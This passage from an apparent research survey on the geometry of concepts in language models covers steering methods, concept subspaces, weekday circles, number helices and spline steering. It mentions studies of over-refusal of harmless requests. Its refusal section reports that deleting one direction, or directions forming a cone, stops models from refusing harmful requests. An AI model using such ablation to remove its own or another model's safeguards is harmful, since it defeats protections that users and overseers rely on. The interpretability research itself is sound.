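A vocabulary of three words shows the difference. Let "father" have the vector (0, 0), "mother" (1, 0) and "friend" (0.5, 1). The log-odds of "mother" against "father" are the first coordinate of λ, so w = (1, 0) is a perfect probe for gender. At λ₀ = (−3, −0.65), the probabilities are 86% for "father", 4% for "mother" and 10% for "friend". Adding 3w to λ₀ makes "father" and "mother" equally likely, but it also raises "friend" to 21%. Dual steering instead adds a multiple of w to φ, which doesn't change φ's second coordinate, here the probability of "friend". This moves λ to (0, −1.50), where "father" and "mother" are again equally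 likely and "friend" stays at 10%.

The first part of Park and colleagues' theorem states that dual steering changes the output as little as possible for a given probe score. It assumes that such a minimum exists. The second part states that it also minimises the change to everything unrelated to the concept, which requires two further assumptions:

- The probe score alone determines the probability of the concept, even for activations far from the training data.
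- The concept changes all word pairs by the same odds. If "mother" is three times as likely as "father", then "aunt" must be three times as likely as "uncle", and words outside the pairs must not depend on the concept.

Park and colleagues found that dual steering worked better than plain addition in Gemma-3-4B, both for changing verb forms and for switching from English to French. It also worked better in MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images and has the same kind of output formula. Dual steering also better preserved the ranking of unrelated outputs. When they used plain addition to steer the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, the top result partway through was a picture of a cat and a dog together. Dual steering shifted probability directly from cat pictures to the corresponding dog pictures.

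Adding the mean difference of the activations narrowed this advantage for some concepts because it kept the total probability of the word pairs nearly constant. The first of the two assumptions failed in practice, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these experiments. At the same probe score, activations produced by dual steering usually gave the concept a lower probability than natural activations did.

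The pattern of Haufe and colleagues and dual steering both turn a probe into a displacement by multiplying it by a matrix. The pattern uses the covariance of the activations, which recovers the mean difference between the two classes in the data. Dual steering uses the inverse covariance of the word vectors, which gives the step that raises the probe score with the least change in the output. These displacements can differ, so the mean difference isn't necessarily the best steering vector either.

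### The same correction in earlier layers

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend dual steering from the last layer to earlier ones using J, the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the activation h at the chosen layer. With H = Cov(γ | λ), a small push δ changes the output by a KL divergence of about

½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ.

The probe w at the last layer becomes q = Jᵀw at the earlier layer, and the best push points along G⁻¹q, with a small correction when G has no inverse. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) checked the approximation for the KL divergence in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. For small pushes, the measured change was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted change, with a median of 1.00.

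Wang and colleagues tested three changes of verb form, comparing steering methods at strengths that made the new form equally probable. In the median case, steering with the mean difference changed unrelated outputs 1.4 times as much as FishBack in GPT-2 Small, 2.2 times as much in Llama-3-8B and 1.8 times as much in Qwen3-8B. Adding q itself, which is equivalent to replacing G with the identity matrix, changed them 1.3, 1.8 and 2.5 times as much as FishBack. The correction therefore helps, though the mean difference did better than FishBack in around 30% of cases. The figures for the two larger models cover early and middle layers. About three quarters of the way through those models, FishBack's advantage over adding q was no longer significant.

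Verb forms suit this method because they come in clean word pairs, unlike truthfulness. The method also has to compute a new push for every context, since J and H depend on the text. Picozzi avoids this by averaging G over a set of reference prompts. The resulting updates worked on new prompts and disturbed the reference prompts less than updates based on ordinary distance, so a researcher can correct for the geometry and still steer with one fixed vector.

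## When does a concept need more than one direction?

On the idealised weekday circle, deleting one of the two coordinates leaves some information about the day. If only the first coordinate remains, Tuesday coincides with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday and Thursday with Friday, which leaves four distinct values. The best guess is then right four times out of seven, compared with one in seven for a blind guess. If only the second coordinate remains, all seven days keep distinct values, but Tuesday and Wednesday are just 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 on the circle, so a little noise would make them hard to distinguish. Days share a value only if the remaining axis runs through the centre and one of the days. Deleting both coordinates puts every day at the same point, so no probe can tell them apart.

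### The rank of a concept

The rank of a concept is the number of dimensions it takes up. We can measure it by computing the average activation for each value, subtracting the overall average, and counting the dimensions that the resulting vectors span. Measured this way, a concept with K values has rank at most K − 1, so a two-valued concept never has a rank above 1, whatever its shape. The weekday circle has rank 2, but seven days all equally far from one another would have rank 6. The theorem in *LEACE* implies that the rank is also the smallest number of directions we must delete before linear probes do no better than a constant guess.

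Real averages come from finite samples and contain noise, so seven measured averages nearly always span six dimensions. Researchers therefore need a way to decide which dimensions belong to the concept. Naowarat and colleagues propose four tests for any candidate subspace, using linear probes for the concept and for a second concept:

- Retention: how accurately a probe reads the concept inside the subspace.
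- Leakage: how accurately a probe reads the concept from what is left after deleting the subspace.
- Purity: how often a probe for the second concept is wrong inside the subspace.
- Interference: how often a probe for the second concept is wrong on what is left.

Retention and purity should be high, and leakage and interference should be low. The researchers used separate data for finding the subspace, training the probes and testing them.

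They compared five estimators on short biographies processed by the language model BERT, with gender (two values) and profession (28 values) as the concepts. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) take the subspace spanned by a classifier's weights. Centroid PCA uses each class's average activation, and the covariance method uses the covariance between activations and labels. LEACE also uses that covariance, but first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. The figures are percentages, and the last row gives the best achievable value.

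| Estimator | Gender retention | Gender leakage | Profession retention | Profession leakage | Profession purity | Profession interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| LDA | 99.3 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| Centroid PCA | 99.2 | 58.2 | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
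| Best case | 99.1 | 53.5 | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

All five subspaces let a probe read gender almost perfectly. But another probe could still read gender with 98.7% accuracy after the logistic regression subspace was deleted. So one direction is enough if we judge the rank of gender by retention, but not if we judge it by deletion. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that the representation is redundant and that a concept may have no unique subspace.

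LDA and LEACE have the same retention and purity because both read the concept with the same weights. LEACE deletes along the differences between the class means, while deleting the LDA subspace removes the directions of the weights. When noise is correlated, these directions don't coincide, so deleting the LDA subspace leaves part of each mean difference in place. High leakage therefore doesn't always mean that a concept has a higher rank than expected.

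Retention alone is also easy to achieve. Using as many random directions as there are professions retained 53.4% accuracy in predicting profession, compared with 30.0% for always guessing the most common one.

The estimate also depends on which values of the concept the researchers have. Naowarat and colleagues studied two concepts in the speech model HuBERT, the speaker and the phone (the speech sound being pronounced). A 40-dimensional subspace contained almost all the information about the speaker when they used the same 40 speakers to find it and to train the probes. To find a subspace that would work for new speakers, they applied LEACE to recordings of 1,172 other people and varied the number of dimensions.

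| Dimensions | Speaker retention | Speaker leakage | Purity (phone errors inside) | Interference (phone errors outside) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| 768 (whole space) | 80.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 92.1 |

The speaker subspace is not clearly complete at any row of the table. Each added dimension captures a little more about the speaker, and after the first few hundred, the subspace also holds most of the information about phones. A rank for speaker identity therefore means little without a tolerance for leakage and a limit on how much of other concepts the subspace may contain. The same problem could arise for any concept with an open-ended list of values, such as faces or languages.

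### Steering with points drawn from a shape

A subspace that holds a concept should also help produce it. Appapogu and colleagues built the benchmark MAxBench to test this for shapes of any kind. They pick random points from the recovered shape, move a model's activations towards them, and check whether the output expresses the full range of the concept.

The benchmark covers animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences for each item, each ending with the item's name, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt". The researchers recorded the activation just before the name. They held back some items, and sometimes whole categories such as reptiles, when fitting the shapes.

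They compared ten methods, which cover five kinds of geometry:

- Single direction: the mean difference, and ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to both detect and produce the concept.
- Affine subspace: principal component analysis (PCA), factor analysis, a linear probe, a "Schatten" probe that favours low rank, and the mean differences between all pairs of values.
- Collection of directions: the sparse autoencoder atoms that best predict the concept.
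- Mixture of Gaussians: one of many local regions, each with its own centre and small subspace.
- Manifold: a spline, which is a smooth curve, through the average activations of ordered values.

For the flat shapes, a random point is s = Lz + b, where the entries of z come from a normal distribution centred on zero. The affine methods set the offset b to the average activation of the concept's examples. The single directions and the autoencoder atoms use b = 0. Steering replaces the activation h with

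h′ = (1 − α)h + αs,

so α = 0 changes nothing and α = 1 moves the activation all the way to the point. The researchers used 30 points for each of five test prompts. A language model scored the outputs from 0 to 2 on AxBench's three criteria (concept, fluency and instruction following). A fourth score, also from 0 to 2, measures diversity by how evenly the outputs cover different instances and categories. The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of all four.

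The next table gives average scores over the concepts for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3.5-4B and two sizes of Gemma 3. "Even sampling" starts from the same offset as the affine methods but spreads the points equally in all directions around it, without using a subspace. "Prompting" means asking the model to talk about the concept.

| Method | Gemma (1B) | Gemma (27B) | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
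| Mean difference (one direction) | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction) | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Autoencoder atoms | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| PCA (affine) | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Factor analysis (affine) | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| Linear probe (affine) | 1.54 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Schatten probe (affine) | 1.56 | 1.38 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
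| Pairwise mean differences (affine) | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Even sampling | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

The affine methods beat both single directions in every model. The margin was small in Llama, where the affine scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.45 to 0.50. Prompting beat every other method in the three larger models. It did poorly in Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model, because that model often failed to mention the concept when asked.

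The affine shapes also generalised beyond the examples used to fit them. In Gemma-3-1B, factor analysis produced 72 mentions of animals not in its fitting data, compared with 41 for the mean difference and 6 for ReFT-r1.

A control with random nouns makes the scores harder to interpret. Random nouns such as "mirror" and "bus" share no obvious concept, so their shape should score poorly and improve as it gains dimensions. Appapogu and colleagues saw this in Gemma-3-1B and Llama. In Gemma-3-27B, however, some real concepts scored below the random nouns. Either the tested shapes don't fit those concepts in that model, or the methods failed to find the right ones.

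### Starting in the right place

Most of the evidence suggests that the affine methods' lead comes from the offset rather than the extra directions. Setting the offset b to zero while keeping the same directions lowered the scores in all four models. The number of directions mattered much less. In Gemma-3-1B, the affine scores stayed roughly level from 1 dimension to 16, with slight gains for some concepts.

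The separate scores fit this explanation too. In Gemma-3-1B, the score for whether the concept appeared at all rose from 0.63 with the mean difference to between 1.50 and 1.64 with the affine methods, while diversity rose only from 1.42 to between 1.49 and 1.55. The pattern was similar in the other models. Extra directions should mainly increase diversity, by helping a model cover more of a concept, such as birds and fish as well as mammals.

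Some of the offset's advantage comes from how the benchmark samples points. Since z is as likely to be negative as positive, about half the sampled points on a line through the origin lie on the side away from the concept. With an offset, points on both sides can still be close to the concept's examples. Ordinary steering avoids this by always adding the vector in the chosen direction. Appapogu and colleagues also tried that, but the outputs were often limited to a few instances of the concept. The low scores for single directions therefore show that they are poor at generating the whole range of animals or countries, which is harder than making a model mention animals.

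As with the weekdays, the offset also includes whatever else the prompts have in common, such as a prediction that a noun comes next. This shared part may be useful for steering, but it isn't specific to the concept.

If the centre matters more than the directions around it, a concept may be closer to a prototype than to a direction. In the prototype view, a concept is a typical example, and activations near that example belong to the concept. Appapogu and colleagues see indirect support for this view in the even-sampling baseline, which scored 1.39 in Gemma-3-1B, well above the single directions and not far below the affine methods.

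The support for prototypes over directions is limited to the smallest model, though the offset result holds in all four. In the other three, even sampling scored between 0.31 and 0.63, far below the affine methods with the same centre, and the text from Llama and Qwen was mostly no longer fluent. So a point can start from the right centre and still fail if it moves away in arbitrary directions. Testing the centre alone, with no random movement, would help show how much of the failure comes from the added noise.

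The spline results point the same way. The researchers evaluated splines mainly on the days of the week, where the values have a natural order. The scores for the three larger models were:

| Method (days only) | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Affine methods | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
| Spline, some days held back | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
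| Spline, all days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

When given all seven days, the spline was the best method in Gemma-3-27B, matched the affine methods in Qwen and did worse than them in Llama. The comparison favoured the spline, because the affine methods were never given the full week. A flat subspace contains many points that don't correspond to any day, yet steering towards random points in it produced the days nearly as well as following the curve. MAxBench therefore gives good evidence that the days need more than a line through the origin, but little evidence about whether the right shape is flat or curved.

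### One refusal direction or a cone of them?

Refusal has only two values, so its rank, measured by class averages, is 1. Researchers still disagree about how many directions it has because they are counting the directions that control whether a model refuses. Arditi and colleagues reported that adding one vector makes models refuse and that deleting the same direction stops them from refusing. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) argues that many directions have both effects and that these directions form a cone.

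A cone contains every combination of its basis vectors with coefficients that are not negative:

C = {λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N : λ_i ≥ 0}, without the zero vector.

The basis vectors b₁, …, b_N are perpendicular, and N is the dimension of the cone. A two-dimensional cone is a quarter of the plane. Unlike a subspace, the cone doesn't contain the opposite of each basis vector, which would weaken refusal. In a refusal cone, every direction must pass the same two tests. Adding more of the direction must make refusal more likely, and deleting it must stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

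The directions in a cone all control the same behaviour, while the two axes of the weekday circle carry different information. The dimension of a cone therefore measures how many ways there are to control that behaviour, and a single direction can be enough even when the dimension is high.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They sampled 256 random directions from each cone to check that the whole cone worked, not just its basis vectors. The weakest directions became less effective as the dimension grew, particularly in smaller models, so the limit on a cone's dimension is gradual.

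The adding test alone can't show that a cone contains separate mechanisms. Suppose refusal depends only on a single weighted sum w·h, where w has length 1. Five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with w. Every direction in their cone then has a cosine of at least 1/√5 with w, so adding any of them raises the sum. Deletion is a stricter test, because if an activation lies along w, deleting one of the five vectors lowers the sum by only 20%. The successful deletions are therefore the better evidence that refusal depends on more than a single weighted sum.

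Wollschläger and colleagues also found that deleting one refusal direction weakened another in later layers, even though the two were perpendicular. They then searched for directions where deleting either one left the strength of the other unchanged throughout the model. Several directions met this condition and affected refusal more than random vectors did, though the effect declined as the search went on. The search used the same target responses every time, so the directions may not capture fully distinct mechanisms. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) report cones for the truth of simple statements as well, so the pattern may not be limited to refusal.

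*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for the single-direction view. It defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions that controls it reliably. Control should improve up to that number and then level off, both when adding the behaviour and when removing it. The researchers tested subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. One dimension was enough for refusals that come from safety training.

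This is consistent with the cones. Wang and colleagues obtained their directions in three different ways, and all three gave comparable control in Qwen, as did two of the three in Llama. The word "single" in the original claim could mean that one direction is enough or that only one particular direction works, and the evidence supports only the first meaning.

Other kinds of refusal look less simple. Wang and colleagues also studied models told to refuse every request, however harmless, and even five dimensions didn't control this behaviour reliably. Deleting them had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's text less coherent. General refusal may still have five or fewer dimensions, because the researchers took these directions from the last token of finished answers, where an activation may reflect a refusal without having caused it. The directions from safety refusals also did little to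 suppress general refusal, which is better evidence that the two differ.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared refusal directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond a model's abilities. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Each direction came from only 32 prompts on each side of the contrast, and small samples can produce low cosines even for one concept, as they did for the story vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues. But the directions clustered by type, with safety refusals in one group and refusals due to missing information or abilities in another, which noise alone wouldn't explain.

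Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed how the models refused, for example by citing the law or by expressing confusion. At the reported strengths, most of the directions produced refusals nearly all the time, which would hide differences in how well they work. Deleting the directions showed the differences between them more clearly. Without the safety direction, the models still refused around 30 to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues explain both results by proposing that all types of refusal share a core and that each type also has its own features.

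*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that explaining 80% of the variance in activations takes more principal components for refusals of harmless requests than for refusals of harmful ones. The number of components also grows when the requests are more varied, so it doesn't reliably indicate how many directions control the decision to refuse.

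## When is a concept curved, and does steering along the curve help?

The number of dimensions a concept spans doesn't determine its shape. The seven days would have rank 2 whether they lay on a circle, along a bent line or at random places in a plane. To show that a concept is curved, researchers need to find its values arranged in order along a curve. They also need to move activations along that curve and see the output change to match before they can say the curve matters.

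### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues searched for such shapes without deciding in advance which concepts to look for. They first defined what makes a feature genuinely two-dimensional. A feature fails their test if some rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as dog breeds might be. A circle passes because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

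They then grouped the atoms of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and examined the principal components. Besides the circles of days in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found circles for months in both models and for years of the 20th century in GPT-2. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups on a score that combined both parts of the test. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component was a kind of intensity that set the circle's radius, so the shape was closer to a cone.

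To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers fitted a plane in which the days lie on a circle, moved the activation to another day's position on that circle, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer scores almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. When they varied both the angle and the distance from the centre, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

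GPT-2 also has circles for weekdays and months, but it answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Finding a circle therefore doesn't prove that the model computes with it. Gupta and colleagues cite a result by Feucht and others that supports the same conclusion for cyclic concepts in Llama.

### A helix for numbers

Numbers go on without returning to the start, but their last digits repeat. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both patterns in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-J's activations for the numbers up to 360, a Fourier analysis showed strong repetition with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the first principal component also rose roughly in a straight line. They combined the two in a generalised helix,

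h_a ≈ C B(a), with B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …),

where a is the number, T takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100, and linear regression supplies the matrix C. The period of 100 was partly a guess based on our decimal system.

A helix makes addition simple because adding two numbers adds their angles. For 37 + 48, this means moving 7 steps around the circle with period 10, then 8 more. These 15 steps end at the position for 5, the last digit of 85. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

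To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a problem with the wrong number and replaced that number's activation with the helix's prediction for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the score (logit) of the right answer at the best layer. "Components" means the first nine principal components of the real activation, the same number as the helix has terms.

| Task | Whole activation | Components | Helix |
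|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix did better than the components in addition, subtraction and telling odd from even, but worse in the other three tasks, so these models probably represent more about numbers than the helix captures. The evidence for addition is strong. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result can't be explained by nine terms being able to fit anything. Numbers left out of the fit also followed the pattern. Deleting the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole activation, but this tests only the flat subspace containing the helix, and the result would be the same if the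 numbers were arranged differently within it.

### Where the curves come from

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by Modell and others, treats a concept as a set of values with distances between them and examines how faithfully a model preserves those distances. In an OpenAI text embedding model, colours formed a cycle of hues, which joins red and violet through purple. Ordering by wavelength would have put them at opposite ends of a line. In GPT-2, the years of the 20th century lay on a roughly logarithmic scale, with more space between recent years. Neither result includes an intervention to test whether the model uses this geometry.

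Such shapes may come from the text the models learn from. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them, so January and March appear together as often as June and August. They prove that this symmetry determines the geometry in word embedding models, and their predictions also match the geometry in large language models.

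A small calculation with weekdays shows how this can produce a circle. Let two days have a similarity of 1 if they are the same, 0.5 if they are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Because the similarity depends only on the interval, the matrix of similarities breaks down into waves that go around the week a whole number of times:

| Times around the week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength (eigenvalue) | 2.00 | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

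The first wave is the same for every day, so it can't distinguish them. The next strongest waves are cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7), the coordinates of day k on the circle. A model with room for only a few dimensions would keep this pair first. If every pair of different days were equally similar, all the remaining waves would be equally strong, and the days would be equally far from one another in six dimensions.

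The geometry of the months survives even when Karkada and colleagues remove every sentence that mentions two months. They prove that the geometry is this robust when a hidden variable controls the statistics. For months, this variable could be the time of year, which also affects how often each month appears near words like "snow". This explains why circles are common and why a model could have a circle that it never uses.

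### From Monday to Thursday by two routes

On the idealised weekday circle, which has radius 1, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). Halfway along the straight line between them, the activation is at (0.05, 0.22), only 0.22 from the centre. It is 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, which is almost as far as neighbouring days are from each other. Halfway along the arc, the activation is also equally far from Tuesday and Wednesday, but only 0.45 from each.

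If we always choose the nearest day, both routes pass through the days in order. They divide their length differently:

| Nearest day | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 36% | 14% | 14% | 36% |
| Arc | 17% | 33% | 33% | 17% |

The straight route also gives a much weaker signal in the middle. If a model scores each day by the dot product with its position, the seven scores range only from −0.22 to 0.20 at the midpoint of the straight line, compared with −1 to 0.90 halfway along the arc. We might therefore expect the model's predictions to be spread across the days partway along the straight line, then switch quickly to Thursday. But both routes end at the same point, so someone who just wants to change Monday into Thursday doesn't need the arc.

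### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the two routes at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They grouped the activations at the last token by the correct answer, reduced them to 64 principal components and averaged each group. Then they drew a cubic spline through the averages. For days and months, the curve closes into a loop.

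They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for everything else. Taking the square roots of the probabilities makes ordinary distance a sensible way to compare these lists. The outputs for the weekdays also formed a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to the days next to it.

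For steering, they moved the activation through 50 points between each pair of values, either along the curve or in a straight line. At each point they measured how far the output p was from the nearest point q on the output curve, using

D(p, q) = −log Σ √(p_i q_i),

which is zero if the two lists of probabilities are the same. The table gives the total deviation over a path, averaged over pairs. The two correlation columns compare distances between activations, measured along the curve or in a straight line, with distances along the output curve.

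| Concept | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight | Deviation, along curve | Deviation, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to normal ones than steering along a straight path did. Along the curve, the probability moved steadily from one day to the next, but on the straight path it often jumped between values that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, words unrelated to the concept became more likely than any of its values.

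Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. For days, months and letters, the resulting paths matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. They conclude that the two curves reflect one underlying geometry, and that steering means finding the right geometry instead of the right direction.

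The same approach worked for shapes that the model can't have learned from its training data. The researchers assigned ordinary nouns to the points of a five-by-five grid and prompted the model with a long random walk over the grid. The activations formed a curved sheet, and moving along one of its coordinates changed the row but not the column, or the reverse. In a small video model of a car in a valley, steering along the curved path moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering along the straight path produced blurred images. The distances in the video model also had a correlation of 0.99, but this is weak evidence because the researchers computed the "output" probabilities from the activations' own distances to points on the curve.

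The language experiments have a related problem. Layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, and the last token's activation there mainly encodes the answer the model is about to give. The activations and outputs could therefore share a geometry only because so little computation separates them.

The two steering methods differed in more than their paths. Straight steering replaced the entire activation, while curved steering replaced only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Testing a straight path within the same 64 components would show how much of the improvement comes from the curve.

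*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) supports the claim about intermediate points by studying how a language model represents a normal distribution it has inferred. Steering with the average difference between activations for means of 300 and 700 can shift the model's predictions to a mean of 500, but the predictions then spread out much too widely. Steering along the curve of distributions with a standard deviation of 100 shifts the mean and largely preserves the spread. For comparison, an equal mixture of the two end distributions would also have a mean of 500, but a standard deviation of 224.

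### Is there anything between the days?

A spline passes smoothly from Monday to Tuesday whether or not the model uses the points in between. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that Mistral does use them. "Very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday, as if position on the circle also encoded the time of day.

Gupta and colleagues' steering experiments around the weekday circle produced stepwise changes at layer 2 and smoother ones at layer 28. They also found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but these were at most about 6 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a different direction,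 derived from the contrast between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday circle.

The points in between may instead represent uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly they favoured one day. As the prompts became more balanced, the activations mostly stayed at the angle of one of the two days and moved 21 to 27% closer to the centre. Wurgaft and colleagues also found uncertainty in a separate dimension. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model became less certain when asked about larger numbers of days, and its activations formed a rough cylinder of stacked circles.

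Finally, Gupta and colleagues collected almost 50,000 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. At first the days seemed to spread into the gaps between them, with a typical scatter of 0.65 of the circle's radius. They then swapped each of the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the activations for all seven days. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven separate clusters. Most of the apparent spread came from the surrounding text, which shifts the whole circle without turning it.

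Steering to a fixed point on the curve ignores the shift. Gupta and colleagues instead add the difference between two points on the curve to the current activation. When both points are named days, this is the difference between two average activations, so seven averages are enough to steer from any day to any other. The spline adds only the points in between, which have no known meaning for weekdays. Such points could be more useful for ages, where a curve fitted to some values can supply the missing ones, or for continuous concepts such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave to future work.

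### How much a fitted curve can prove

The leading principal components show whatever varies most across the chosen prompts, so they show the day if the prompts differ mainly in the day. When Gupta and colleagues also varied the clock time, the first component encoded the time and the weekday circle moved to the second and third. Other prompts might have moved the circle to later components, which are rarely plotted.

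A smooth curve through the averages for the seven days is no evidence either, because a spline can pass through any seven points in any order. The order of the days is better evidence. Gupta and colleagues checked that the shortest round trip through the seven averages follows the calendar. This would rarely happen by chance, because there are 360 possible round trips, ignoring starting point and direction.

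The spline lies in a flat subspace, which for the weekdays has at most six dimensions because each point on the spline is a weighted sum of the seven averages, with weights that add up to 1. A method that uses the whole subspace can reach every point on the curve, which may be why flat subspaces did nearly as well as the spline in MAxBench. The curve also shows which points in the subspace are normal and which values are neighbours.

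Fitting a spline also requires knowing the order of a concept's values. Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order of the letters and ages and the coordinates of the grid. They could read the order of the days and months from the first two principal components only because those concepts already formed near-circles there. It's hard to say what order or coordinates one would use for refusal or sycophancy, which they name as cases for future work.

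*Curveball Steering* (2026) uses kernel principal component analysis, so it doesn't need an order. It maps activations into a new space through a nonlinear function, steers in a straight line there and maps the result back, so the size of the change depends on the starting point. This worked better than steering with ordinary principal components in some cases, including on a dataset about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The paper found that the best steering vector differed between parts of that dataset. This is consistent with a curved concept, but also with several regions that each have their own direction.

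### Searching without labels

Other methods look for manifolds without a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder usually divides a manifold among many atoms, so Bhalla and colleagues group the atoms. They compared several ways to group them and chose Ising couplings, which estimate how strongly two atoms influence each other's activity after accounting for the other atoms. The groups matched ones they had already identified using labels for colours, days and temperature, and also included new structures.

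In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) work directly with the activations of image models and define a concept as a manifold of any shape, represented by the cloud of points on it. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) study language models. They take 100,000 token activations from a layer and compress them to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. They then use the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN to find dense groups and give each token a degree of membership in each group.

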